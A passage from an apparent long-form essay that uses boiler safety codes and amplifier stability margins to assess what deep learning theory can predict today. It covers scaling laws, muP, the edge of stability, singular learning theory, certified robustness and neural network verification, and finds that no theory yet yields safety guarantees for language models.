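In March 1905 an old backup boiler exploded and destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Thomson (2013), in *Learning from Ignorance*, a history by a safety consultant, notes that the boiler had been inspected the previous December. Investigators blamed a "hidden defect". After a second explosion in the state in 1906, Massachusetts set up a board to write boiler rules, which it published in 1908. ASME formed its own committee in 1911 and published its first national code in 1915. According to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*, most states later wrote the code into law.

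The first code was 114 pages long and mostly practical. Thomson reports that it defined the maximum allowable working pressure, set a minimum distance between rows of rivets, specified how much steam relief valves had to be able to release, and limited certain cast-iron parts to 160 pounds per square inch. An engineer could check a boiler against most of these rules with a ruler, a gauge and some arithmetic.

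After the code was published, it still had to be applied uniformly. At the code's centenary, ASME's president recalled that in 1914 there was no system for doing this, and that "it needed to be built".

Railways had a separate law. In 1911 the U.S. Congress made it illegal to run a locomotive in interstate traffic unless its boiler was safe, and appointed federal inspectors. *Running Out of Steam* (2007), a study of their work, concludes that inspection sharply reduced defects through the 1920s, but at high cost. Safety stopped improving after 1932.

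Inspectors couldn't prevent every explosion. Moggridge's *Report to Board of Trade* covered 68 British explosions in 1913–14, including many in pipes, valves and drying cylinders. In 29 cases, the equipment had been under regular inspection. Defective material was not to blame in 14 of those 29, so even a perfect examination of the metal would have missed the cause.

### How much did thermodynamics help?

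Thomson reports that American boiler explosions had fallen to almost zero by about 1970. Over the same period, engineers raised steam pressures from at most about 10 atmospheres in the nineteenth century to around 160 in modern power stations. Thomson credits better operation, better steel, reliable welding, methods of finding hidden cracks, and a better understanding of how metal fractures, but does not list thermodynamics.

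The reason is that thermodynamics mainly answers a different question. It relates heat to work, and limits the share of heat that an engine can turn into work to

1 − T₂/T₁

T₁ is the temperature of the steam and T₂ is that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. Water boils at about 180 degrees Celsius at 10 atmospheres and at almost 350 at 160 atmospheres. With a condenser at 40 degrees, this raises the limit on efficiency from about 31% to about 50%. Engineers could use this result to calculate how much higher pressure could improve efficiency, and this made strong boilers even more important.

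To find out whether the boiler will hold, they need mechanics. The stress in the wall of a thin cylinder is

stress = pressure × radius / thickness

A typical boiler on the western rivers was 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. At the legal maximum pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, the stress in the walls was 110 × 21/0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. If corrosion removed half the thickness, the stress would double. The engineer had to compare this stress with the strength of that particular boiler's metal, including its joints, rivet holes and cracks.

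Thermodynamics did have some uses in safety, such as helping engineers work out how large a relief valve must be from the properties of steam. But the timing suggests that it doesn't deserve much credit. American steamboats had been getting safer per mile since the 1820s, well before physicists established the laws of thermodynamics. In Britain, recorded deaths kept rising for about twenty years after the laws were established.

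Better materials and construction are the best explanation for the long decline. Enforced rules come second, and the 1852 law is the clearest evidence that they helped. Rules also spread good practice to owners who would otherwise have ignored it. *Pressure vessel safety*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory article, goes further and attributes the reliability of modern pressure vessels to codes and standards. The two causes are hard to separate after 1915, because the code required many of the better materials and methods.

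Hoogland's argument is stronger if "theory" includes the study of how metal breaks. That knowledge helped engineers decide which cracks were dangerous and how much safety margin a pressure vessel needed. The history of steam power therefore gives more reason to study how a technology fails than to expect a theory of what makes it perform well to make it safe.

### A margin that a customer can measure

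Aircraft designers had a much better theory, and the American military wrote stability margins into its specifications. For example, it required the X-29 to have a 45-degree phase margin.

Engineers can convert a phase margin into the extra delay that a feedback loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. If the loop gain falls to 1 at 10 radians per second, a margin of 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians, allows 0.079 seconds of extra delay. A margin of 35 degrees, the most that the X-29 could realistically achieve, allows 0.061 seconds. A slow computer or actuator can add enough delay to use up either margin.

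This makes the margin convenient to use in a contract. The customer can set the figure before anyone has designed the aircraft, and the same figure can apply to very different designs. Engineers can also estimate the margin from the measured response of the finished system, so the customer doesn't have to trust the manufacturer's model. The boiler test had the same advantage, because an inspector could test a boiler by pumping water into it without knowing how its maker had calculated its strength.

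A safety requirement needs an agreed quantity to measure, a test for it, a threshold, and someone who can reject a product that doesn't meet the threshold. The American law of 1838 provided for inspectors but set no agreed test or threshold. British insurers tested boilers but couldn't shut them down. The American law of 1852 supplied all four, and the number of explosions fell.

The person who can refuse can also make an exception, as officials did for the X-29. The exception was defensible for a research aircraft with a few specially trained pilots. The rule was still useful because officials had to decide openly to accept a smaller margin. Without it, the designers could have reduced the margin without asking anyone.

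Meeting the threshold doesn't make an aircraft safe in conditions the test leaves out. The Gripen's phase margin, for example, no longer applied once its control surfaces fell behind their commands. Taylor's boiler failed for a similar reason, since the test had covered pressure but not uneven heating. Regulators therefore have to add tests when they learn about new kinds of failure, as happened with the boiler code.

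### Frontier-AI laws

American states have begun to regulate the developers of the most advanced AI models, mostly by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

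None of these duties requires a model to meet a numerical margin before release. The reporting duties most resemble Britain's 1882 Act, under which officials learned about explosions after they happened. Such information is valuable, and Marten had complained of how hard it was to collect. The Illinois audits go further, since an outsider can check whether a company has followed its own framework. But each company writes its own framework, so two developers could both pass an audit while accepting very different levels of risk.

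Lawmakers could add a threshold, but they would first need something suitable to measure. A boiler inspector could compare the test pressure with the working pressure, and a flight-control engineer can measure phase. AI models have no agreed measure of how far they are from dangerous behaviour.

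## What can the theory of deep learning predict today, and who uses it?

Researchers can often predict a large language model's average error before training it, and can choose some of its training settings by experimenting on a much smaller model. Developers use these results mainly to save computation. The theory can't yet predict what a particular network will learn or how it will behave in rare situations, so it doesn't give inspectors a test for networks comparable to the pressure test for boilers.

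A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A language model is a network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors on examples. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means p was typically about 14%. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose, such as network size and the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step.

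### Learning mechanics

Imbue's *learning mechanics*, a note from April 2026, describes a field that still trains networks largely by "intuition, folklore, trial and error". It announced a paper that predicts something better. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a physics-like theory of training is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. In the revised version of November 2026, they give five lines of evidence:

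- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. For example, networks that can only compute linear functions learn the strongest patterns in their data first, and ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions before complicated ones.
- Networks become easier to describe as their width, the number of units in each layer, approaches infinity. Physicists similarly describe a gas without following each molecule.
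- Some overall measurements, such as the loss, follow simple laws.
- Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters. If a developer doubles both the learning rate and the number of examples used in each step, and takes half as many steps, basic training follows nearly the same path.
- Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

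The last line of evidence is less settled than the others. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that whether two networks seem to represent the world similarly depends heavily on how researchers compare them.

Learning mechanics aims to predict average-case behavior accurately instead of bounding the worst case. A worst-case bound must hold for every possible dataset, including ones with no pattern to learn, so it is often too loose to help an engineer. An average-case theory can be far more precise because it describes typical networks and realistic data. But a safety guarantee would have to distinguish a model that fails disastrously in one conversation in a million from one that never does, and the two have almost the same average loss.

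### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at the AI laboratory DeepMind and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because even such a model couldn't predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The researchers choose E, A, B, α and β to fit the results of training runs.

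Developers need such a formula because computation is expensive and they must decide how to divide it between model size and training data. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget, a model twice as large can train on only half as much data.

Under an earlier scaling law from 2020, most of any increase in computation should go toward a larger model. With ten times the computation, the model should be 5.5 times larger and trained on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the mistake to the learning rate. The earlier researchers had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to. Under the new fits, size and data should increase about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase in computation.

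Hoffmann and colleagues tested this using the same amount of training compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much data, would do better. They then trained one, called Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and needed less compute to run.

The table applies the formula to both models, using corrected constants that other researchers published later: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

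| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher was large enough but was trained on too little text. According to the formula, 1% more data would have lowered its loss nearly three times as much as 1% more parameters. A model with about 45 billion parameters, trained on about 920 billion tokens, could have matched Gopher with half the computation.

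The improvement from 2.00 to 1.97 looks small because no model can reduce the loss below 1.82. Even with 100 times Chinchilla's computation, divided in the best way, the predicted loss would fall only to about 1.89.

### Corrections to the 2022 fit

The constants in the table come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), in which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published graph. They found that the 2022 constants fitted these points badly. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 caused much of the error. One of the original researchers confirmed that the fitting software had also stopped too early.

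Because of the mistake, the published formula implied a recommendation of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The corrected formula gives about 20, which agrees with the two other methods in the 2022 paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found inconsistencies in the reported model sizes, but the main conclusions still held.

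One of those other methods is also biased. The researcher trains models of several sizes with the same amount of computation, fits a parabola to their losses, and takes its lowest point as the best size. The true curve isn't a parabola, so this estimate can be wrong. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Meta's published data for Llama 3 and found that it overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. At the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, this would waste 6.5% of the computation, which the paper values at about $1.4 million.

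Czech and colleagues also list users of the method, including DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon. Scaling laws are therefore widely used in industry, and an error in fitting one can be expensive.

### How far ahead the formula can see

A formula with five adjustable constants can fit past results well and still predict new ones badly. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to the runs in the original data that used less computation, then used it to predict runs that used up to 50 times as much. The formula had fitted the full dataset well, but these predictions were noticeably worse. *Skaling* (2026) found a similar problem in two newer datasets, where the Chinchilla formula explained more than 99% of the variation within the data, but its errors beyond that range were several times larger than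 those of a revised formula. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the two formulas did about equally well.

Li and Maddison's alternative draws more directly on theory. They treat training as a noisy descent into a bowl that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, and calculate how far the descent gets in a given number of steps. Their formula also accounts for the number of examples used in each step, which the Chinchilla formula leaves out. In their tests, it predicted losses better than the Chinchilla formula at up to 1,000 times the computation used for fitting, though the largest models had only about two billion parameters.

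The most convincing test is a forecast published before the training run. The open research project Marin made one for a language model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which used 300 times less computation than the run. The approach has also worked in particle physics, where *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models and predicted the losses of five larger ones to within 0.66%.

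These percentages make the predictions look slightly better than they are, because the unavoidable part of the loss is most of the total. The predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is only 1.3%, so an error of 1% could hide most of the benefit of doubling a training budget. A prediction with an error of 0.2% is accurate enough to be useful.

Other attempts have gone less well. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a literature survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce and estimates from small models unreliable. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that the usual error bars are too narrow when developers extrapolate, and the decisions at stake can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

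Forecasting loss accurately is also not enough to predict what a model will be able to do. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that as models grow, performance on a particular task may improve, level off or get worse while the average loss keeps falling. Marin forecasts scores on some standard tests with a second formula that relates loss to test results, but calibrating that formula requires a test and earlier models.

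Developers also don't always follow the recommendation of 20 training tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a company that expects many users may care more about the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers therefore train a smaller model on far more data than recommended. The largest models are still often trained close to the recommended ratio, according to Czech and colleagues.

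Nobody can yet derive the exponents α and β from a description of the data and the network. Simon and colleagues list this as an open problem and compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws, which astronomers used before physicists explained them. Black could calculate his amplifier's gain from the values of a few resistors, but a developer with a new kind of network has to train dozens of small models to estimate the exponents.

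### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

A learning rate that is too low wastes training time, and one that is too high can make the loss shoot up. The best value normally falls as networks get wider, so a developer can't copy it from a small model. Maximal-update parametrization, or muP, is a set of rules for adjusting the initial weights and learning rates so that the best setting stays nearly the same as width changes. Greg Yang and colleagues developed it from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks.

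A single unit illustrates the reason. It adds up n inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. Suppose the inputs are all about 1 in size. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the size of the sum grows only as the square root of n. Starting with weights of about 1/√n keeps that size near 1.

Training changes the weights in a coordinated way. The optimizers that developers commonly use for language models move every weight by roughly the learning rate, η, in whichever direction reduces the error. On a similar input these changes all push the sum the same way, so they add up to about nη. If η stays fixed, a wider network changes its output much more at each step. Dividing η by the width solves the problem:

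| Width (n) | Change in the sum if η = 0.001 | Change if η = 0.128/n |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| 8,192 | 8.2 | 0.13 |

Different layers need different rules. A language model's first layer, the embedding layer, looks up a list of numbers for each token instead of adding up many inputs, so its learning rate doesn't need to shrink. The last layer needs smaller weights than usual. With the usual weights, an infinitely wide network can fit its data while its internal features barely change, which isn't how useful networks learn. Simon and colleagues explain that features either stay frozen or change under every workable way of scaling with width, and muP is one where they change.

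This can save a lot of computation. A model with one-sixteenth the width and the same depth has roughly 1/256 as many weights, so training it on the same data takes about 1/256 as much computation. A developer could try 20 learning rates on the small model for about 8% of the computation of one full-sized run. In practice nobody would run 20 full-sized trials, so the realistic alternative is often a search that uses less computation and finds a worse learning rate.

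muP has users outside theory departments. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a rule descended from muP set the learning rate of Marin's 25-billion-parameter model. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GQA-μP*, a group that includes engineers from the chip maker Cerebras, extended the rules to a memory-saving design for language models. They note that muP can be hard to derive for new designs, so each change to a network may require more mathematics.

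The theory doesn't fully explain why muP works so well. Its results are for infinitely wide networks, and real ones are far from that. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) notes that the first formal proof of learning rate transfer across widths covers only linear networks. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that muP helps mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

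In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) removed parts of muP one at a time to see which mattered. With AdamW, a common optimizer, nearly all of muP's benefit came from its higher learning rate for the embedding layer. Developers could get most of that benefit by changing this one setting in an ordinary network.

### The edge of stability

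The learning rate also has a limit that looks very much like the limit on a feedback amplifier. Consider a single weight x with loss λx²/2, where λ is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends. The slope of the loss is λx. Gradient descent, the basic training method, subtracts η times the slope at each step:

new x = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

The weight approaches zero if 1 − ηλ is between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. If λ is 19, each step multiplies the weight by −0.9, so it alternates in sign and shrinks toward zero. If λ is 21, each step multiplies it by −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is more than 100 times its original size.

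A real network has a different curvature in each direction, and researchers call the largest one its sharpness. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there, although simple theory suggests that developers should keep it safely below that value. Once the sharpness reaches that value, the loss starts to jump up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods, according to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026).

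Training is kept from diverging by changes in the curvature from place to place. In the loss yx²/2, for example, a second weight y sets the curvature in the x direction. The slope in the y direction is x²/2, so each step lowers y by ηx²/2, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, this is only 0.0005 per step when x is 0.1, but 0.45 when x is 3. If y rises above 20, the swings in x grow until they push y back below 20, and then they die down.

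Sharpness also tends to rise in real networks, which brings them back to the limit. Theorists understand the restoring effect fairly well, and Simon and colleagues report that predictions of it closely match experiments. They say no one has yet explained quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would settle.

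The comparison with Nyquist's limit is exact for the simple loss λx²/2. Gradient descent is a feedback loop, since each step measures an error and subtracts a multiple of it. A disturbance that changes sign at every step comes back around the loop multiplied by ηλ/2 and in phase, so it reinforces itself. Nyquist's test therefore gives the same limit, ηλ = 2, and the gain margin is 2/(ηλ). A network at the edge of stability has a gain margin of 1, or 0 decibels, which an amplifier designer would not accept.

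The comparison is less close once the network reaches the limit. An amplifier designer chooses the loop gain and keeps it below the limit, whereas in training the curvature moves to the limit by itself. The nearest equivalent in telephony is an amplifier that has already started to oscillate, where overload lowers the gain until the oscillation stops growing. That amplifier is useless, but a network at the edge of stability keeps learning, so crossing the linear limit is a normal part of training.

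Engineers also used Nyquist's test to decide whether to build an amplifier, whereas the edge of stability mainly explains what the learning rate does. Doubling the learning rate halves the sharpness at which training settles, so a higher rate leads the network to flatter regions. Simon and colleagues list it as an open question why this sometimes helps networks handle new data. A developer can't use either result to tell whether the trained network will behave safely, since a network can train without diverging and still learn something harmful.

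Most of the evidence comes from training on the whole dataset at every step, while developers train language models on small batches. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) explains that small batches have a related limit, at which shrinking the batch can cause divergence. The simple threshold of 2/η doesn't carry over directly.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, the subject of Hoogland's steam-engine talk, is a statistical theory of learning. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ (not the curvature λ above), measures how quickly good settings become rare as the required accuracy rises. The volume of settings with excess loss of at most ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ.

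Suppose two models each have two parameters, x and y. In the first, the excess loss is x² + y², so both parameters must be right. The settings with excess loss of at most ε form a disc of area πε, which gives λ = 1. In the second, the excess loss is x², and y doesn't matter. The area is then proportional to √ε, which gives λ = 1/2. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the area 100-fold in the first model but only tenfold in the second.

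Watanabe's results apply to Bayesian learning, which averages over all settings of the parameters, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Under suitable conditions, the expected excess error on new data is about λ/n after n examples. An ordinary statistical model with 1,000 parameters has a λ of 500. A singular model of the same size with a λ of 20 would need one twenty-fifth as many examples to reach the same error. This helps explain how a model with very many parameters can do more than memorise its data.

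The theory also predicts sudden changes. A Bayesian learner prefers the group of settings with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ ln n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 5, and a more complicated one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 20. The learner stays with the simple solution until it has seen about 14,000 examples, then switches to the complicated one. Researchers have observed similar abrupt changes as networks develop new internal mechanisms. It is much easier to anticipate that such changes can happen than to predict when a particular language model will go through one.

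This theory also differs from practice. Training follows one path from one starting point and may never reach the settings that a Bayesian learner would prefer. Nobody has proved in general that training and Bayesian learning give the same result. Simon and colleagues still think this research shares a goal with learning mechanics, though it uses different tools.

### Is the theory useful yet?

An AI safety researcher who reviewed the original version of Simon and colleagues' paper in April 2026 thought its title was overstated. The reviewer argued that most of the theory explains things experimenters had already found. In the reviewer's view, muP was the main practical success, but engineers could have found it by experiment or with a simple model. The engineers the reviewer had spoken to didn't find academic theory useful for training language models. The reviewer also objected that learning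 mechanics isn't aimed at working out what a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit one.

The reviewer partly retracted this within days, after reading more of the earlier research. muP, which the reviewer had seen as the work of one unusually talented person, built on years of results about how signals pass through very wide networks. The reviewer accepted that this line of research had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that held up in practice, but kept the larger claim, because no theory yet explains why networks handle new data so well or which features they will learn.

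The first objection is only partly right. The argument for dividing the learning rate by the width takes a few lines, and Kalra and Barkeshli's result suggests that an experimenter could have found most of the benefit by chance. But a theory that leads to the right rule sooner still saves effort, and bridge builders could also have found many of their rules by trial. The engineers' opinions are anecdotal, and Marin's training run is a clear counterexample.

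The objection about particular networks is stronger, and Simon and colleagues largely concede it. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour and goals to psychology. They say their theory is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They hope it will help researchers who study internal mechanisms, for example by establishing when a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity.

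Sorting the results by what people have actually done with them gives a lopsided picture:

| Result | Documented use | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Dividing a budget between model size and data, and forecasting loss | Cheaper training |
| muP | Choosing a large model's learning rate from small trials | Cheaper training |
| Rules for batch size | Adjusting the learning rate when the batch changes | Cheaper training |
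| Theory of optimizers | Designing faster training methods | Cheaper training |
| Linear approximations of networks | Tracing a model's outputs to particular training examples | Either |
| Edge of stability | Explaining how the learning rate affects training | Mostly scientific |
| Singular learning theory | Studying how internal mechanisms develop | Safety research |

Tracing outputs to training examples could help investigators find the source of harmful behaviour, but it could also help developers choose data that makes a model more capable. Singular learning theory is the only entry whose users mainly have safety in mind, and they still use it for research, not to approve or reject models.

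## What would a safety guarantee for a neural network require, and what has been proved?

A safety guarantee requires a precise specification of what the system must and must not do, a model of the system and its surroundings, and a proof that the modelled system meets the specification. Researchers have produced such guarantees for some narrow properties of neural networks, such as keeping a simulated drone stable. Nobody has produced one for a property like "does not harm people", so developers and buyers rely on measured rates of bad behaviour instead.

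### From amplifiers to chatbots

For Black's amplifier, the specification is that every disturbance dies away. The model is the loop's measured response to steady tones, and Nyquist's test supplies the proof. The surroundings hardly matter, because no speech signal can make a stable linear amplifier oscillate.

A specification that a chatbot answering medical questions "does not harm people" would have to settle whether an answer counts as harm when the chatbot can't tell who is asking. For example, explaining which common drugs are dangerous together helps a nurse prevent a poisoning, but it could also help a poisoner. A guarantee would also need a model of what people do with the answers, which is much harder to measure than a feedback loop's response.

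A network is easier to model than an amplifier in one respect. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and internal value, and they see complexity rather than secrecy as the main obstacle. One graph can show an amplifier's response at every frequency, whereas a chatbot with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A proof therefore has to cover prompts in enormous groups rather than one at a time.

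### Small changes to an image

An attacker can often change an image classifier's answer by altering the image so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. This weakness is easy to specify, so researchers try to prove that no alteration smaller than some radius r can change the answer. They usually measure an alteration's size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which range from 0 to 1.

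Randomized smoothing gives such a proof for a network of any design. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a noisy copy gets the top answer with probability p, which must be above one half, the radius is

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

A fraction p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.16.

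The formula comes from the worst case for a given p, in which a flat boundary separates the images that get the top answer from those that don't. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the top answer's side, the original image is 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary, and an attacker has to move it that far before the top answer loses its majority.

A more general formula, which *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) sets out, also uses the probability of the second most common answer:

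r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

This helps when the remaining votes are scattered. With σ = 0.5, a top answer with 80% of the votes has a radius of 0.42 by the simple formula, but 0.62 if no other answer has more than 5%.

A radius of 1.16 is small. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image shifts each colour value by about three-quarters of one level on a scale of 0 to 255.

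The method is also slow, because it has to estimate p from many noisy copies of each input. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number in the tens or hundreds of thousands per input. If 10,000 copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that p is above 99.93%, which gives a radius of 1.60 when σ is 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 1.91.

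*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high where security is critical. It uses a network with a limit on how fast its outputs can change as the image changes. If the top answer leads by 0.6 and each unit of alteration can reduce that lead by at most 1.5, no alteration smaller than 0.4 can change the answer. This method needs no sampling, and *LipNeXt* extends it to networks with billions of parameters.

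Both methods prove that a network's answer stays the same under small changes to the input, but they don't prove that the answer is correct. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign could give the same wrong answer for every image within a large radius. The specification is also hard to apply to language, where a small change such as adding the word "not" should change the answer.

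### Checking the network itself

Verification tools use a network's weights to try to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. They first calculate bounds on each unit's output. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the tools split the problem into cases.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One unit outputs x − y when that is positive and zero otherwise, a second does the same with y − x, and the network adds the two outputs. We want to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output is at most 1, so bounding the units separately gives a total of at most 2, which is too weak to prove this. But if x is at least as large as y, the second unit outputs zero and the total is at most 1. If y is larger, the first unit outputs zero, so the total is again at most 1.

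Each unit can double the number of cases, so 100 units could produce about 10³⁰ cases. Good tools use tighter bounds so they have to split only a few units.

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 30 sets of problems, up from eight teams and 25 sets in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182, leaving about 6% unsolved.

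The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier, has about 1/500 as many parameters as Chinchilla. The problems designed to test transformers, the type of network behind current language models, used versions with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

The regions are often tiny too. In one robotics problem, the tools must prove that a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre.

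The problems closest to a chatbot's safety use classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, including one trained to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model, which nobody verifies, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The tools then try to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in a box containing the number lists for a set of known rephrasings. A user's new rephrasing could fall outside the box.

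Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. The table gives Ladner and colleagues' figures for networks trained this way. The last column counts images that the network labels correctly and for which the tool proved that no permitted change would alter the label. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard collections of small images.

| Images | Permitted change to each colour value | Correct | Correct and proved robust |
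|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels out of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 level out of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary networks label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Designers who want a larger margin for error have to give up some performance, as with Bode's stability margins.

The tools themselves can be wrong. The fourth-place tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave only one. Rounding causes some of the difficulty, because many tools analyse the network as if it used exact arithmetic, but a computer runs it with limited precision. The organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that other software can check.

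AI has made such tools easier to build. Two researchers built Vibecheck using Anthropic's Claude Code for two months. It came second, solving only 56 fewer problems than the winner.

### Controllers that provably settle

The closest match to Nyquist's guarantee is a stability proof for a neural network that controls a machine. For the proof, researchers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that, like energy, is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, the machine settles at the target.

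If a disturbance x grows by 20% per step on its own and a controller subtracts 0.5x, the disturbance shrinks to 0.7x and V = x² falls by about half at each step. The guarantee covers only disturbances that the controls are strong enough to reduce, as with an unstable aircraft. If the controller can subtract at most 1, V falls only when the disturbance is smaller than 5.

When the controller is a neural network, nobody can do this algebra by hand, so a verification tool has to show that V falls at every point in the region. The competition includes this problem for a drone that moves in two dimensions, with a network of 275 parameters and six inputs. Other problems require a proof that a machine which starts in a safe state stays in one. Their networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and two to six quantities describe the machine.

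These guarantees cover behaviour over time, and engineers could use them for small controllers. The drone proof, though, uses a second neural network to model the physics of flight, so the proof applies to the real drone only as far as that network is accurate.

### Proofs about language models

Researchers have proved things about much larger language models, but mostly about their average error. A generalization bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. In a simple version, training chooses a model that takes C bits to describe, using n independent examples. With 99% confidence,

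error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(C ln 2 + ln 100)/(2n)]

A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits. With 10 billion examples, the square root is about 2, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. If someone can compress the model to 1 billion bits, the square root falls to 0.19. A compressed model that was wrong on 10% of its training examples would be wrong on at most 29% of new ones.

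Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression in this way to obtain the first meaningful bounds for large language models in 2023. By 2024 they had extended the approach to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The bounds concern how well a model predicts the next token in text like its training data. They don't cover an attacker who chooses prompts to cause a failure. They are also loose because, as Simon and colleagues note, networks do better on new data than classical theory can guarantee.

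Another approach uses knowledge of how a network works inside. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues studied tiny transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. The simplest way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, that takes about 17 million runs, and each extra number multiplies the work by 64. A researcher who knows which parts of the network compare the numbers can cover many lists with one calculation.

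Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways to construct a proof. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty was the part of the weights that looked like noise. A proof has to assume this noise does as much damage as possible at each stage, and the assumed damage builds up through the network. A better theory of deep learning might help by showing when the noise must cancel.

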